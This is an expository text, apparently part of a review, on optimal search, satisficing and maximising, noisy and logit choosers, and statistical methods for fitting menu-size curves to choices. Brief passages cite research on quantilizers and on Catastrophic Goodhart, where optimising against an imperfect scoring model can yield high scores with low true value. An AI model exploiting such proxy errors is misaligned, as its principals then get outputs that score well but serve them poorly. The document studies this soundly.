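Suppose the best option so far is worth y. Examining another adds X − y if its value X is higher, and nothing otherwise, so the expected gain is E[max(X − y, 0)]. The gain gets smaller as y rises, and the reservation value r is the point at which it equals the cost:

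E[max(X − r, 0)] = c

Another look is worthwhile only until the searcher finds an option that scores at least r. A flat has a 30% chance of scoring above 70, and those that do exceed 70 by 15 points on average, so a buyer who already has a flat scoring 70 can expect to gain 4.5 points from one more viewing. A threshold of 70 is therefore optimal for a buyer who would give up at most 4.5 points of quality to avoid a viewing. For values spread evenly from 0 to 1, *Applications. Markov Models* gives r = 1 − √(2c), where c is the most value a searcher would give up to avoid one look, for c up to 1/2.

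For exponential values with mean m, the equation gives r = m × ln(m/c). Halving the cost raises the threshold by 0.69 times the mean, provided the original cost was no more than the mean. With Gaussian values, each further rise of the same size in the threshold requires a larger proportional cut in the cost. A threshold of 1 is optimal when examining an option costs 0.083 standard deviations, a threshold of 2 when it costs 0.0085, and a threshold of 3 when it costs 0.0004.

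The number of options does not appear in the equation, but a chooser with many options left might still have reason to be pickier. Dean's lecture slides show by working backwards that this is not so:

1. With one option left, the chooser should examine it if the best so far is below r, and stop if it is above r. This follows directly from the definition of r.
2. With two options left and the best so far below r, the chooser should continue, because examining even one of them is worth its cost.
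3. With two left and the best so far above r, the chooser will still hold something above r after one more look, and by step 1 will then stop. So the decision is only whether one look is worth its cost, and it is not.
4. The same argument applies with three options left, then four, and so on up to any number.

The best strategy is therefore to take the first option above r and, if none appears, to go back to the best one seen. A threshold satisficer with a best-seen fallback does exactly this, and the threshold is the same for 5 options as for 50.

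Caplin and colleagues prove that the threshold doesn't depend on the size of the menu or the number of options left, even when choosers sometimes fail to work out an option's value. If each period of effort lowers utility by κ and succeeds with probability q, the effective loss per option is κ/q. Making the options harder to evaluate lowers q and so lowers the threshold.

The result depends on being able to return to earlier options. When a refused offer is lost and the number of offers is limited, the best threshold depends on how many offers remain. Russo (2023) shows this in *Optimal Stopping* for a seller with a deadline, and *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers* (2025) gives the relationship as a step-by-step formula.

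Weitzman extends the rule to options that look different in advance, which he describes as closed boxes with different costs and distributions of rewards. Each box has its own reservation value, which does not depend on the other boxes. The searcher opens the boxes in descending order of reservation value and stops when the best reward found exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. The standard for stopping therefore falls as the search goes on. A menu-size curve is harder to interpret when the boxes differ, because the options do not come from one distribution and their order may be related to their value. If the boxes are identical, the rule reduces to a single fixed threshold.

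### Is this satisficing or maximising?

A buyer's curve can level off even when the buyer searches optimally, if each viewing carries a penalty. Suppose the penalty is 4.5 points. On a list of 50 flats, the buyer whose threshold is 70 sees 3.3 on average (1/0.3) and takes one worth 85. The viewings subtract 15 points, which leaves 70. A buyer who viewed all 50 would take a flat worth 98 but lose 225 points to the viewings. An observer who measures only the quality of the chosen flat would rate the second buyer higher.

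The net result of 70 equals the threshold because, as McCall shows, the reservation value with an unlimited supply of offers is the conditional mean minus the expected cost of search. For someone who searches optimally, the gap between the threshold and the plateau is therefore the average amount spent on searching.

McCall and Weitzman both describe this behaviour as maximising, because the threshold gives their searchers the highest expected reward after costs. A maximiser in the narrower sense, who examines every option, is then the special case in which search is free.

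Simon knew that an acceptance level could be optimal. The appendix to his 1955 paper derives the best acceptance price for a house seller on each day before a deadline, which is the price the seller can expect on average by waiting. He objected that the calculation requires nearly complete information about future offers. A seller without that information would start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers came in, which Simon called "a more bumbling kind of rationality". His main argument was that people generally do not know their search costs either. On this view, a satisficer finds a workable threshold without calculating the optimal one.

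Two people with the same threshold and fallback have the same menu-size curve, even if one calculated the threshold and the other arrived at it by habit. Changing the search conditions may help tell them apart. Dean notes that the optimal threshold falls when search costs rise, rises when values are more spread out around the same mean, and moves one for one with the mean when the spread is constant. A threshold set by habit might not change. But Simon's satisficer also lowers the threshold when good options are hard to find, so a change in the predicted direction does not prove the chooser calculated it, and the size of the change would be better evidence.

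Caplin and colleagues ran a test of this kind. In one version, students could change their selection at any time, and the computer paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment within two minutes. The longer a student searched, the more likely it was that the moment had already passed, so the optimal threshold fell over time. The students' choices showed no sign of a falling threshold. Of the comparisons that could test each model, 24% contradicted a fixed threshold and 32% contradicted a falling one. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have been using a rule of thumb, as Simon proposed.

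The curve can level off even when the chooser examines every option. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, point out that their satisficing model can also describe people who examine everything but are indifferent between all the options that are good enough. A tenant who cares only whether a flat scores at least 70 might view all 50 flats and pick at random from those that do. The chosen flat would score 85 on average, the same as if the tenant had taken the first one to pass.

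## Which other ways of choosing give the same curves?

Other ways of choosing can also produce the rising curve expected of a maximiser or the plateau expected of a threshold satisficer. For example, someone who misjudges every flat can still choose better ones from longer lists, and someone with no standard for what is good enough can stop doing better once lists exceed ten flats. Some ways of choosing make the average choice worse as the number of options grows. Unless stated otherwise, the options are independent draws from one distribution, in an order unrelated to their value.

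### Rising curves without perfect maximising

A noisy maximiser examines every option but misjudges values, and takes the one that seems best. Suppose true values are Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each judgement adds an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation s. Write eₙ for the average best of n independent standard Gaussian values, which is 1.54 for 10 options and 2.51 for 100. Liu and Chamberlain (2019), in *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?*, derive the resulting curve to work out what a company gains by measuring its product ideas more accurately before choosing among them. For a single choice, the derivation is short:

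1. Apparent values are Gaussian with standard deviation √(σ² + s²). The highest of n apparent values is therefore √(σ² + s²) × eₙ above the mean on average.
2. Part of that height is error. When values and errors are both Gaussian, an option's true value is on average only σ²/(σ² + s²) times as far above the mean as its apparent value.
3. Multiplying the two gives

chosen value = μ + σ²/√(σ² + s²) × eₙ

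A perfect maximiser gains σ × eₙ, so the errors multiply the gain by σ/√(σ² + s²) at every menu size. If the errors are as large as the spread of values, the chooser keeps 71% of the gain, whether there are 5 options or 5,000. The shape of the curve therefore doesn't show whether the chooser makes errors. A correlation of 0.5 between options would lower a perfect maximiser's curve by the same proportion.

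Asking choosers what they think their option is worth would help. With 100 options and s equal to σ, the chosen option seems to be 3.55 standard deviations above the mean but is really 1.77 above it. Liu and Chamberlain warn that better measurement lowers the apparent value of the top option while raising its true value. They also note that a bias shared by all the options does no harm, because it leaves their ranking unchanged.

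A satisficer can also produce a rising curve by setting a higher threshold for longer menus. Suppose a buyer with a list of n flats sets the threshold so that each flat has a 1/n chance of passing. The threshold is then 80 for 5 flats and 98 for 50. If no flat passes, the buyer goes back to the best one. This buyer averages 82.4 from 5 flats and 97.9 from 50, while a maximiser averages 83.3 and 98.0. No realistic experiment could tell the two apart by their averages, although the satisficer views only about two-thirds of each list.

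*Prophet Inequality on I.I.D. Distributions* (Li, Wu and Wu, 2022) proves that this threshold works well for any continuous distribution of non-negative values. The searcher cannot return to a rejected option and gets nothing if no option meets the threshold. Let θ be the threshold, X the value of one option, and G the average of max(X − θ, 0), the amount by which X exceeds θ (zero if it does not).

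1. The best option exceeds θ by no more than all n excesses added together, so the expected maximum is at most θ + nG.
2. Only one option in n passes, so those that do must exceed θ by nG on average. Their conditional mean is θ + nG.
3. At least one option passes with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. The searcher therefore gets at least this fraction of the expected maximum.

The fraction is 75% for two options and 65% for ten, and it never drops below 1 − 1/e, or 63%. *The IID Prophet Inequality with Limited Flexibility* (2022) proves that no single threshold can guarantee more for every distribution. If the expected maximum grows without limit, this satisficer's average does too.

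Even if the threshold rises with the number of options, the curve may level off. *Mean-only Prophet Inequalities* (2026) describes a rule that accepts the first value above half the expected maximum and averages at least that much, even when the options come from different distributions. With exponentially distributed values of mean m, the rule averages 3.6m from 100 options and 4.7m from 1,000, compared with 5.2m and 7.5m for a maximiser. If flats' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, however, the threshold never exceeds 50, so the buyer's average levels off at 75.

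### Plateaus without a threshold

Under limited consideration, the chooser examines only some of the options and chooses among those. If someone looks at no more than k options and takes the best, the curve follows the maximiser's up to k and is then exactly flat at the expected maximum of k draws. For k = 10 and standard Gaussian values, the plateau is 1.54, almost the same as the 1.53 at which a satisficer with a threshold of 1 levels off.

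The two curves approach the plateau differently. The person who considers ten options averages 1.16 from a menu of 5 and 1.54 from menus of 10, 20 and 50. The satisficer, who takes the best option seen if none is good enough, averages 1.12, 1.39, 1.50 and 1.53 from the same menus. The two are therefore easiest to tell apart with menus of about k options. If k varies between people or from day to day, the sharp corner disappears, and an average over many people may look much like a satisficer's curve.

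Someone who picks at random from the options in the top fraction q of the distribution, like the tenant who is indifferent between all flats scoring at least 70, gets the same average quality when at least one option qualifies as a satisficer whose threshold cuts off that fraction. If both use the same fallback when no option qualifies, their curves are identical at every menu size.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor designed an artificial agent around this rule and called it a quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that a maximiser can produce unintended results when its utility function leaves out something its operators care about. For example, an agent told only to make money trading stocks could cause a market crash. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines the quantilizer by a cut-off,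 the lowest utility that a random outcome exceeds with probability at most q. The agent draws from the outcomes above the cut-off in proportion to their original probabilities. A satisficer who meets options in random order chooses among acceptable options in the same way, provided at least one is acceptable.

Choosing from the top tenth of the menu, instead of the top tenth of the distribution, gives a slightly different curve. With uniform scores from 0 to 100, the average is 95 − 45/(n + 1) when n is a multiple of ten, which gives 90.9 for 10 flats and 94.6 for 100. A satisficer with a threshold of 90 and a random fallback also levels off at 95, but averages only 77.6 from 10 flats and is within 0.01 of that limit from 100 flats.

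Errors of judgement can move a satisficer's plateau as well. If the chooser takes the first option whose apparent value reaches t, with Gaussian values and errors, the plateau is

μ + σ²/√(σ² + s²) × λ((t − μ)/√(σ² + s²))

where λ is the inverse Mills ratio from the satisficer's curve. With standard Gaussian values, a threshold of 1 and errors as large as the spread, the plateau drops from 1.53 to 0.92. An observer who ignored the errors would conclude that the threshold was about 0.2.

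*Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) points out that noise does not always lower the average of the options that pass. For example, an accurate chooser with a threshold of −2 rejects only 2% of options, and those that pass average 0.06. With errors as large as the spread in quality, the same chooser rejects 8%, most of them below average, so the plateau rises to 0.11.

### The logit chooser

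A logit chooser takes each option with a probability proportional to e^(x/s), where x is the option's value and s sets the size of the errors. If s is 10 points, the chooser is 2.7 times as likely to take a flat as one that scores 10 points lower. Ortega and Braun credit the economist Daniel McFadden with showing that such choices can come from errors in judging value. If the chooser adds an independent error from a Gumbel distribution of scale s to each value and takes the option with the highest total, the logit probabilities follow exactly. A logit chooser is therefore also a noisy maximiser, but its errors have a different distribution.

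That difference makes the curve level off. With Gaussian values of mean zero, the reason is as follows:

1. The chance of choosing a particular option is its own e^(x/s) divided by the sum of these terms over the whole menu.
2. On a long menu, this sum is close to n times the average of e^(X/s). It then hardly depends on which options the menu happens to contain.
3. The chooser therefore takes options of value x in proportion to how common they are, multiplied by e^(x/s).
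4. Gaussian values are common in proportion to e^(−x²/2σ²). The product of the two factors is proportional to e^(−(x − σ²/s)²/2σ²), which is another Gaussian with the same standard deviation and a mean of σ²/s.

The average choice therefore levels off at σ²/s above the mean of all options. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies this rule as a way to select one of n answers from a language model. For a finite set of possible answers with bounded scores, the average score falls short of its limit by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) extends the convergence to any distribution, including the Gaussian, for which the average of e^(X/s) is finite. For flats scored evenly from 0 to 100 and s = 10, the curve levels off at 90, the same level as for a satisficer with a threshold of 80.

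A menu must contain options as good as σ²/s before the average choice can get there. The share of options near that value is roughly e^(−σ²/2s²), so a menu is likely to include one only when n passes about

n* = exp(σ²/2s²)

On much shorter menus, the few best options account for most of the sum, so the logit chooser usually takes one of them and its curve stays close to the maximiser's.

Physicists know this change from the random energy model, in which a system has many possible states with Gaussian energies. Below a critical temperature, the states with the lowest energies dominate, as *A representation of Gibbs measure for the random energy model* explains. Above that temperature, the far more numerous typical states dominate. If we translate temperature into s, the formula for the transition in *Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices* (2026) gives the same n*.

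If s = σ/3, the plateau is at 3 standard deviations and n* is 90. The table compares this logit chooser with a perfect maximiser and with a noisy maximiser whose Gaussian errors have the same standard deviation as the logit chooser's, 0.43σ. The logit values come from numerical integration.

| Menu size | Maximiser | Gaussian errors | Logit chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
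| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

The change at n* is gradual. With 100 options the logit chooser is already 15% below the maximiser, and with 10,000 it is still 5% below its plateau. With 10 options, Gumbel and Gaussian errors have almost the same effect. Their curves separate only on long menus, because large Gumbel errors are much more common than large Gaussian ones and long menus give them more chances to occur.

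The value of n* is extremely sensitive to s. When s = σ, n* is less than 2, so the curve flattens almost immediately. When s = σ/6, n* is about 66 million, so the logit chooser would look like a slightly careless maximiser on any menu an experimenter could use.

Repeating a menu gives another test. When X is Gaussian with mean zero, the average of X × f(X) equals σ² times the average slope of f, for any smooth function f that does not grow too fast. Let pᵢ be the logit probability of choosing option i. As the option's value rises, pᵢ rises at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/s. Adding up over the menu gives an exact result for every n:

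chosen value = (σ²/s) × (1 − E[p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²])

The sum of the squared choice probabilities is the chance that two separate choices from the same menu agree. The height of the curve, as a fraction of its plateau, is therefore the chance that the two choices differ. With s = σ/3, a logit chooser who sees the same menu twice should choose a different option the second time on 46% of menus of 10 and 71% of menus of 100. This prediction assumes new errors each time, so it could fail for a chooser who remembers the first answer.

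### Curves that fall

The difference between Gaussian and Gumbel errors is part of a wider pattern. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the true value of options with very high apparent values, where apparent value is true value plus an independent error. If the errors have a tail lighter than any exponential, as Gaussian errors do, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the apparent value rises. If the errors have a heavy tail and true values have a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value returns to that of a random option. Gumbel errors have an exponential upper tail, which lies between these two cases.

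These limits also apply to menus. Given the second-highest apparent value on the menu, the option that seems best is a random draw from all options that would seem better than that value. Longer menus raise this value. With heavy-tailed errors, a noisy maximiser's curve therefore rises at first and then falls back towards the average quality of all options.

Suppose one flat in a hundred has a misprinted score, an enormous random number unrelated to the flat's quality. A buyer who trusts the scores finds the best flat if the list has no misprints, and otherwise gets a flat of average quality. The chance of a list without misprints is 0.99ⁿ, so

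chosen value = 50 + 0.99ⁿ × (100n/(n + 1) − 50)

The buyer averages 82 from 5 flats, 87 from 10, 79 from 50 and 68 from 100. The error rate per flat is no higher on long lists, but a long list is more likely to contain at least one error.

Kwa and colleagues considered language models trained to earn high scores from another model. In samples from two of these scoring models, the scores were mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. They also warn that errors in practice probably depend on true value, although their analysis assumes they don't. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the outcome can be worse than a return to the average. With power-law errors, a measure can become negatively correlated with the goal it stands for, so options with higher scores tend to have lower true value.

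Even Gaussian errors can make the curve fall if they grow with the number of options. A buyer with one afternoon for viewings has less time per flat when the list is longer. If the error variance s² is inversely proportional to viewing time, as the variance of an average is to sample size, then s² is proportional to n. With s² = 0.05nσ², the chosen flat is on average 1.04 standard deviations above the mean from 5 options, 1.32 from 20, 1.25 from 40 and 1.02 from 100. Because eₙ grows only as fast as √(2 ln n), the curve must eventually fall whenever s grows faster than √(ln n).

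The order of the options can also make quality fall as the menu grows. Suppose the chooser takes the first option listed with probability b, as some language models tend to do, and otherwise takes the best. If the order is unrelated to value, the gain over the mean is (1 − b) × σeₙ, which rises like a noisy maximiser's. If the list starts with the worst option, the gain is (1 − 2b) × σeₙ. It rises at half the maximiser's rate when b is 25%, stays at zero when b is 50%, and falls with menu size when b is higher. Shuffling the list would remove the fall without changing the chooser.

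### Why a searcher's threshold may depend on menu size

The best threshold is the same at every menu size if the searcher knows the distribution, faces a constant search cost for each look and can return to earlier options. *Rational Choice Overload* (de Lara and Dean, 2024) relaxes the first two assumptions and also considers searchers who plan the whole search in advance.

A searcher who doesn't know the distribution learns from each option. De Lara and Dean's example is a record shop that may be good or bad. After several poor records, a customer may conclude that the shop is bad and leave, even if good records remain. In their model, the threshold rises with the customer's belief that the shop is good, and it stays the same or rises with the number of records still unseen. The starting threshold is therefore at least as high for a longer menu as for a shorter one.

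Rising search costs lower the threshold as the search goes on. For flats whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, if tiredness raises the search cost of the next viewing from 2 points to 8, the best threshold drops from 80 to 60. The threshold depends on how many flats the buyer has already seen, and the length of the list matters only because it limits that number.

Someone who fixes the sample size in advance has no threshold. This model, which de Lara and Dean trace to George Stigler, is a form of limited consideration in which the searcher chooses k by weighing the benefit of more viewings against the effort. If each viewing takes 4.5 points off the result, the best plan is to view four flats. The best of four averages 80, or 62 after the deductions. With a long list, a buyer who decides after each viewing whether to continue averages 70 after deductions.

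De Lara and Dean show that each of these three changes can produce choice overload, in which people stick with a default option more often when the menu is larger. But their examples enlarge a particular menu by adding a worse option. If the extra options are further draws from the same distribution, none of the three changes can lower the average quality of the chosen option. If one more flat is added to the end of a list, for example, the buyer views at least as many flats as before, because the threshold at each step is no lower, and still takes the best one seen.

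A curve can fall if the searcher sets a lower threshold for longer menus. A shopper might do this because they suspect that large ranges contain weaker products, or because they dislike large menus and give up more easily. If a buyer's threshold is 70 for 5 flats but 50 for 50 flats, the chosen flat's quality would average about 81 from the short list and 75 from the long one.

Regret can stop people from searching at all. Auster and Che (2026), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, consider a searcher who knows nothing about how rewards are distributed and tries to keep the worst possible regret as small as possible. Each box contains either a prize worth u or nothing, and opening a box costs c. The worst case is a single prize hidden where the searcher is least likely to look, and every extra box adds a hiding place. When all boxes cost the same, the searcher starts with probability

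(u − c)/(u + (n − 1)c/2)

as long as u is greater than (n + 1)c/2. Once started, the searcher opens boxes in random order until the prize turns up or none are left. If u is less than (n + 1)c/2, the searcher never starts.

For a prize worth 100 and a cost of 10, the chance that the searcher starts is 90% with one box, 75% with five, 53% with fifteen and zero with twenty. If each box actually has a 10% chance of holding a prize, the searcher finds one 9% of the time with one box, 31% with five, 42% with fifteen and never with twenty. More boxes offer more chances of success, until the fear of looking in the wrong place outweighs them. Auster and Che find that a clear starting point, such as a recommendation or one box that is much cheaper to open, can encourage search.

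De Lara and Dean tested several of these explanations on 621 people recruited online. Each participant made ten choices, each from a menu with a default worth 6 points and 1, 10, 15 or 20 other options, whose values appeared as sums written out in words. Participants uncovered the options one at a time in a fixed order, so the researchers could see where each search stopped. One group knew that all values on a menu came from the same distribution, either a good one or a bad one, but not which. The other group knew that all values came from a single distribution, the average of the two.

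Most of the choice overload came from people who started searching but stopped before they reached anything better than the default. That counts against explanations in which large menus discourage people from starting, including the regret model. In the group that could learn about the distribution, people were more likely to stop after seeing values that were more likely under the bad distribution, which suggests learning, and as they got further down the list, which suggests fatigue. The best value seen so far also affected when people stopped, so a sample size fixed in advance can't be the full explanation.

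### Telling the choosers apart

The curves in the table are for independent draws from one distribution, with the chooser's other habits held constant.

| Chooser | Shape of the curve | Observation that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Follows the expected maximum | Takes the best option on every menu |
| Noisy maximiser, Gaussian values and errors | The maximiser's gain times a constant | Overestimates the chosen option, and changes some choices when a menu is repeated |
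| Satisficer whose threshold rises with n | Can follow the maximiser's closely | Stops before the end of the list, at a higher standard on longer menus |
| Satisficer with a fixed threshold | Levels off exponentially fast | Stops at the first option above the same standard on every menu |
| Limited consideration of k options | Follows the maximiser's up to k, then is flat | Examines k options whatever their values |
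| Random choice from the top fraction q | Same as a fixed-threshold satisficer's | Examines options beyond the first good one, and is equally likely to take any good option |
| Logit chooser, Gaussian values | Near the maximiser's at first if s is small, then levels off at σ²/s | Prefers the better of two good options, by a ratio that other options don't affect |
| Noisy maximiser with heavy-tailed errors | Rises, then falls towards the average | Makes its worst choices when one option seems far better than all the others |
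| Noisy maximiser whose errors grow with n | Rises, then falls if the errors grow fast enough | Judges the same option less accurately on a longer menu, and improves with more time |
| Chooser who favours early positions | Rises more slowly, or falls if early options are bad | Chooses differently when the order changes |
| Searcher who learns the distribution | Never falls, and may rise because the threshold does | Stops sooner after a run of poor options |
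| Searcher with rising costs | Never falls, and flattens as the threshold drops | Accepts less as the search goes on, at the same rate on short and long menus |
| Searcher who minimises regret | Can rise, then drop sharply | Refuses to examine anything on long menus, and starts when given a recommendation |

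## How are the curves fitted to observed choices?

Fitting the curves requires choices from menus of several sizes and a measure of how good each chosen option was. The method below converts each choice to a percentile, calculates the probability of that percentile under each model, and compares how well the models predict the choices.

### Collecting the choices

An experimenter who controls the menus can meet most of the conditions for interpreting a menu-size curve by design:

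1. Measure the value of every option in one large pool before anyone chooses.
2. Draw every menu at random from the whole pool, whatever its size.
3. Use sizes that grow by a constant factor, such as 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80, and mix them in random order so that tiredness doesn't affect one size more than another.
4. Shuffle the options on each menu and record their order.
5. Record the value of the chosen option and, if possible, the value of every other option and the order in which the chooser examined them.
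6. Set aside one menu size, preferably the largest, to test predictions from the others.

Increasing the number of options by a constant factor covers a wide range with few conditions, which is useful because the experimenter doesn't know in advance where a satisficer's curve will flatten.

Caplin and colleagues took several precautions of this kind in their arithmetic experiment. The sums were worth about $4 on average and followed an exponential distribution cut off at $35, and the instructions included a graph of the distribution. Neither the first number in a sum nor the largest was correlated with the total, so students couldn't spot good options at a glance. Half the students saw the rounds in reverse order, which made no significant difference to their performance. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) published the data as *Replication data for: Search and Satisficing*, so readers can try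 the fitting method on them.

### From values to percentiles

An option's percentile is the share of the pool that lies below it. In the arithmetic experiment, a sum worth $10 was at about percentile 0.92. For any continuous distribution of values, the percentiles of randomly drawn options are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The same formulas therefore apply to flats, wines and sums of money, and the observer doesn't have to decide whether values are Gaussian or Pareto. Percentiles also keep one exceptional Pareto value from dominating an average, because they never exceed 1.

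When a maximiser chooses from n options, the chosen percentile is u or less with probability uⁿ. The derivative, n × uⁿ⁻¹, is the density of the Beta(n, 1) distribution, which has mean n/(n + 1). For a satisficer whose threshold is at percentile p, the chosen percentile is uniformly distributed from p to 1 if at least one option passes. If none passes, the distribution depends on the fallback.

In a real, finite pool of N options, the observer can rank the options from 1 (worst) to N (best) and use the rank divided by N + 1 as the percentile. If no option appears twice on a menu, the maximiser's mean percentile is then exactly n/(n + 1), even for a small pool. The observer can rank options of equal value at random.

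A quick check is to calculate −n × ln u for each choice and average the results at each menu size. For a maximiser, the average is 1 at every size, because the quantity exceeds x only when u is below e^(−x/n), which has probability e^(−x). For a satisficer with a fixed threshold, the average eventually grows in proportion to n. The check is useful only for careful choosers, because a random choice gives a value of n on average. A maximiser who picks at random 10% of the time would average 2.9 on menus of 20.

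### The two likelihoods

The likelihood of a model is the probability density it gives to the observed choices. For one choice at percentile u from n options, the densities are:

| Chooser | If u is below p | If u is p or above |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | n × uⁿ⁻¹ | n × uⁿ⁻¹ |
| Satisficer, best-seen fallback | n × uⁿ⁻¹ | (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p) |
| Satisficer, last or random fallback | pⁿ⁻¹ | (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p) |

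For a series of independent choices, the observer multiplies the densities, or adds their logarithms, and finds the value of p that gives the highest result.

If a satisficer who finds no option above the threshold takes the best one seen, both models give choices below the threshold the same density, so those choices don't help to tell the models apart. Above the threshold, the satisficer's density is flat, while the maximiser's rises steeply. For example, if the threshold p is 0.8 and the menu has 20 options, a choice at percentile 0.85 is 5.4 times as likely from the satisficer, and one at 0.99 is 3.3 times as likely from the maximiser.

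These formulas assume that choosers make no mistakes, so a single mistake can ruin a fit. Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of 0.8 makes nine ordinary choices from menus of 20 and then accidentally clicks on an option at percentile 0.2. Under both the maximiser model and the satisficer model with the correct threshold, that click has a density of about one in a trillion. The best-fitting threshold therefore drops to about 0.2, although the nine other choices all indicate a threshold of 0.8.

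The simplest remedy is a tremble, which is a small probability ε that the chooser picks at random. Random choices have a density of 1 at every percentile, so the density of each choice becomes

(1 − ε) × the model's density + ε

and the observer estimates ε along with p. Caplin and colleagues considered trembles implausible for their students, because a tremble makes large mistakes as likely as small ones. They instead gave the threshold a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $1 each time a student decided whether to stop. A student who had just evaluated an option worth v would stop with probability Φ(v − r), where r is the average threshold. *A simple satisficing model* uses a similar curve, in which an option whose measured value is exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance of passing.

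If the observer knows the value of every option, a better likelihood is the probability of the choice given that particular menu. Leaving trembles aside, a maximiser takes the best option with probability 1. A satisficer who faces K acceptable options in random order takes each with probability 1/K. This removes the effect of lucky and unlucky menus, since a mediocre choice is still consistent with maximising if it was the best option on a poor menu.

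Complete menus also limit the threshold, though errors make the limits less precise. A satisficer with a best-seen fallback chooses an option that isn't the best on its menu only if that option meets the threshold, so the value of the worst such choice is an upper limit. If the observer also knows the order of search, the value of the best option the chooser ever examined and passed over is a lower limit.

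### How many choices are enough?

The table gives the predictions for a maximiser and a satisficer, assuming neither makes errors. The satisficer's threshold is at percentile 0.8, and if no option meets it, the satisficer chooses the best one seen.

| Menu size | Maximiser's mean percentile | Satisficer's mean percentile | Satisficer's average of −n × ln u | How often the satisficer takes the best option |
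|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 1.05 | 86% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.881 | 1.31 | 62% |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0.898 | 2.19 | 33% |
| 40 | 0.976 | 0.900 | 4.30 | 14% |
| 80 | 0.988 | 0.900 | 8.59 | 7% |

On menus of 5, the mean percentiles of maximisers' and satisficers' choices differ by only 0.01, while a maximiser's percentile varies from menu to menu with a standard deviation of 0.14. An observer would need about 1,600 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. On menus of 20, the difference is 0.054 and the standard deviation is only 0.045, so about ten choices are enough.

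For menus of 5, using the full likelihood instead of the mean reduces the required number of choices to about 180, because the two distributions differ in shape even when their means are close. Using the full likelihood makes little difference for menus of 20. Ten choices by this satisficer from menus of 20 typically favour the correct model by about 600 to 1, compared with 1.2 to 1 for ten choices from menus of 5.

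The number of choices needed to tell a maximiser from a satisficer depends on n(1 − p), the average number of acceptable options on a menu of n options when the threshold is p. About ten choices are enough when this average is 4, as it is for a threshold of 0.8 with menus of 20 or a threshold of 0.95 with menus of 80. With a threshold of 0.95 and menus of only 20, the mean quality is 0.952 for a maximiser and 0.950 for a satisficer, so the observer would need an enormous sample. An experimenter who suspects a high threshold should lengthen the menus before collecting more choices.

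Errors considerably increase the number of choices needed. If both choosers pick at random 10% of the time, comparing their means on menus of 20 options takes about 90 choices instead of 10. The difference between the means hardly changes, but occasional very poor choices make each mean much less precise.

Uncertainty about values has a similar effect. If values are Gaussian and the observer's measurements contain independent errors as large as the spread of the values, the number of choices from menus of 20 needed to compare average measured values rises from about 9 to about 44. Measurement error can also make a perfect maximiser look careless, because the option with the highest measured value is often not the one with the highest true value.

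For more complicated models, simulation is easier than a formula. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends generating many artificial data sets of a given size, analysing each as if it were real, and counting how often the analysis reaches the right conclusion. *Estimating statistical power for structural equation models in developmental cognitive science* applies this approach to choosing between models, where power is the probability of selecting the true one. A simulation for a menu-size study should include errors and an unknown threshold, since the figures above assume the observer knows the threshold and the error rate.

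### The rate of choosing the best option

The rate at which someone picks the best option on the menu is often more informative than the average quality of their choices. A perfect maximiser always picks it. A satisficer with K acceptable options in random order picks the best with probability 1/K. On a long menu of n options, K is usually close to n(1 − p), where p is the probability that an option is unacceptable. Doubling a long menu therefore roughly halves the satisficer's rate, even though average quality has stopped changing.

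If the chooser never makes errors, one choice of an inferior option rules out maximising. The satisficer in the table has an 80% chance of making such a choice within 11 menus of 5 options, or within two menus of 20. If the chooser picks at random 10% of the time, the required number rises to about 50 menus of 5 or five menus of 20, provided the observer knows the error rate. The comparison of means would need about 90 menus of 20.

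An observer who doesn't know the error rate can still distinguish a maximiser from a satisficer by comparing choices across menu sizes. A maximiser who trembles 10% of the time takes the best option on 92% of menus of 5 and 90% of menus of 40. With the same trembles, the satisficer's rate drops from 79% to 13%.

Errors of judgement are harder to rule out, because a noisy maximiser also misses the best option more often on longer menus. How fast its rate of choosing the best option falls depends on how many close rivals that option has. With Gaussian values and errors of equal spread, each doubling of a long menu lowers the rate by roughly 10 to 20%. With values spread evenly between two limits, the number of close rivals keeps growing with the menu, and the rate eventually falls almost as fast as 1/n. The observer has to look at which inferior options are chosen to tell a noisy maximiser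 from a satisficer. A noisy maximiser takes the better ones more often, while a satisficer takes all acceptable options equally often.

Calculating the rate also requires knowing every option on each menu. An observer who knows only the chosen option's value cannot tell whether a choice at percentile 0.9 was the best on its menu, and can use only the distribution of percentiles.

### Comparing the fitted models

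A satisficer with a best-seen fallback and a threshold of p = 1 never finds an acceptable option, so it always takes the best. The satisficing model therefore includes the maximiser as a special case and can never fit worse than the maximising model, even when the chooser is a maximiser. The observer needs a way to decide whether any improvement in fit is more than luck.

Two common scores start from −2 times the log-likelihood and add a penalty for each parameter. The penalty is 2 in the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the logarithm of the number of observed choices in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Lower scores are better. The standard significance test for an extra parameter isn't reliable here, because p = 1 is at the edge of the possible range. A safer test is to simulate many data sets from the fitted maximiser, fit both models to each, and see how often the satisficing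 model improves the fit by at least as much as it did for the real data.

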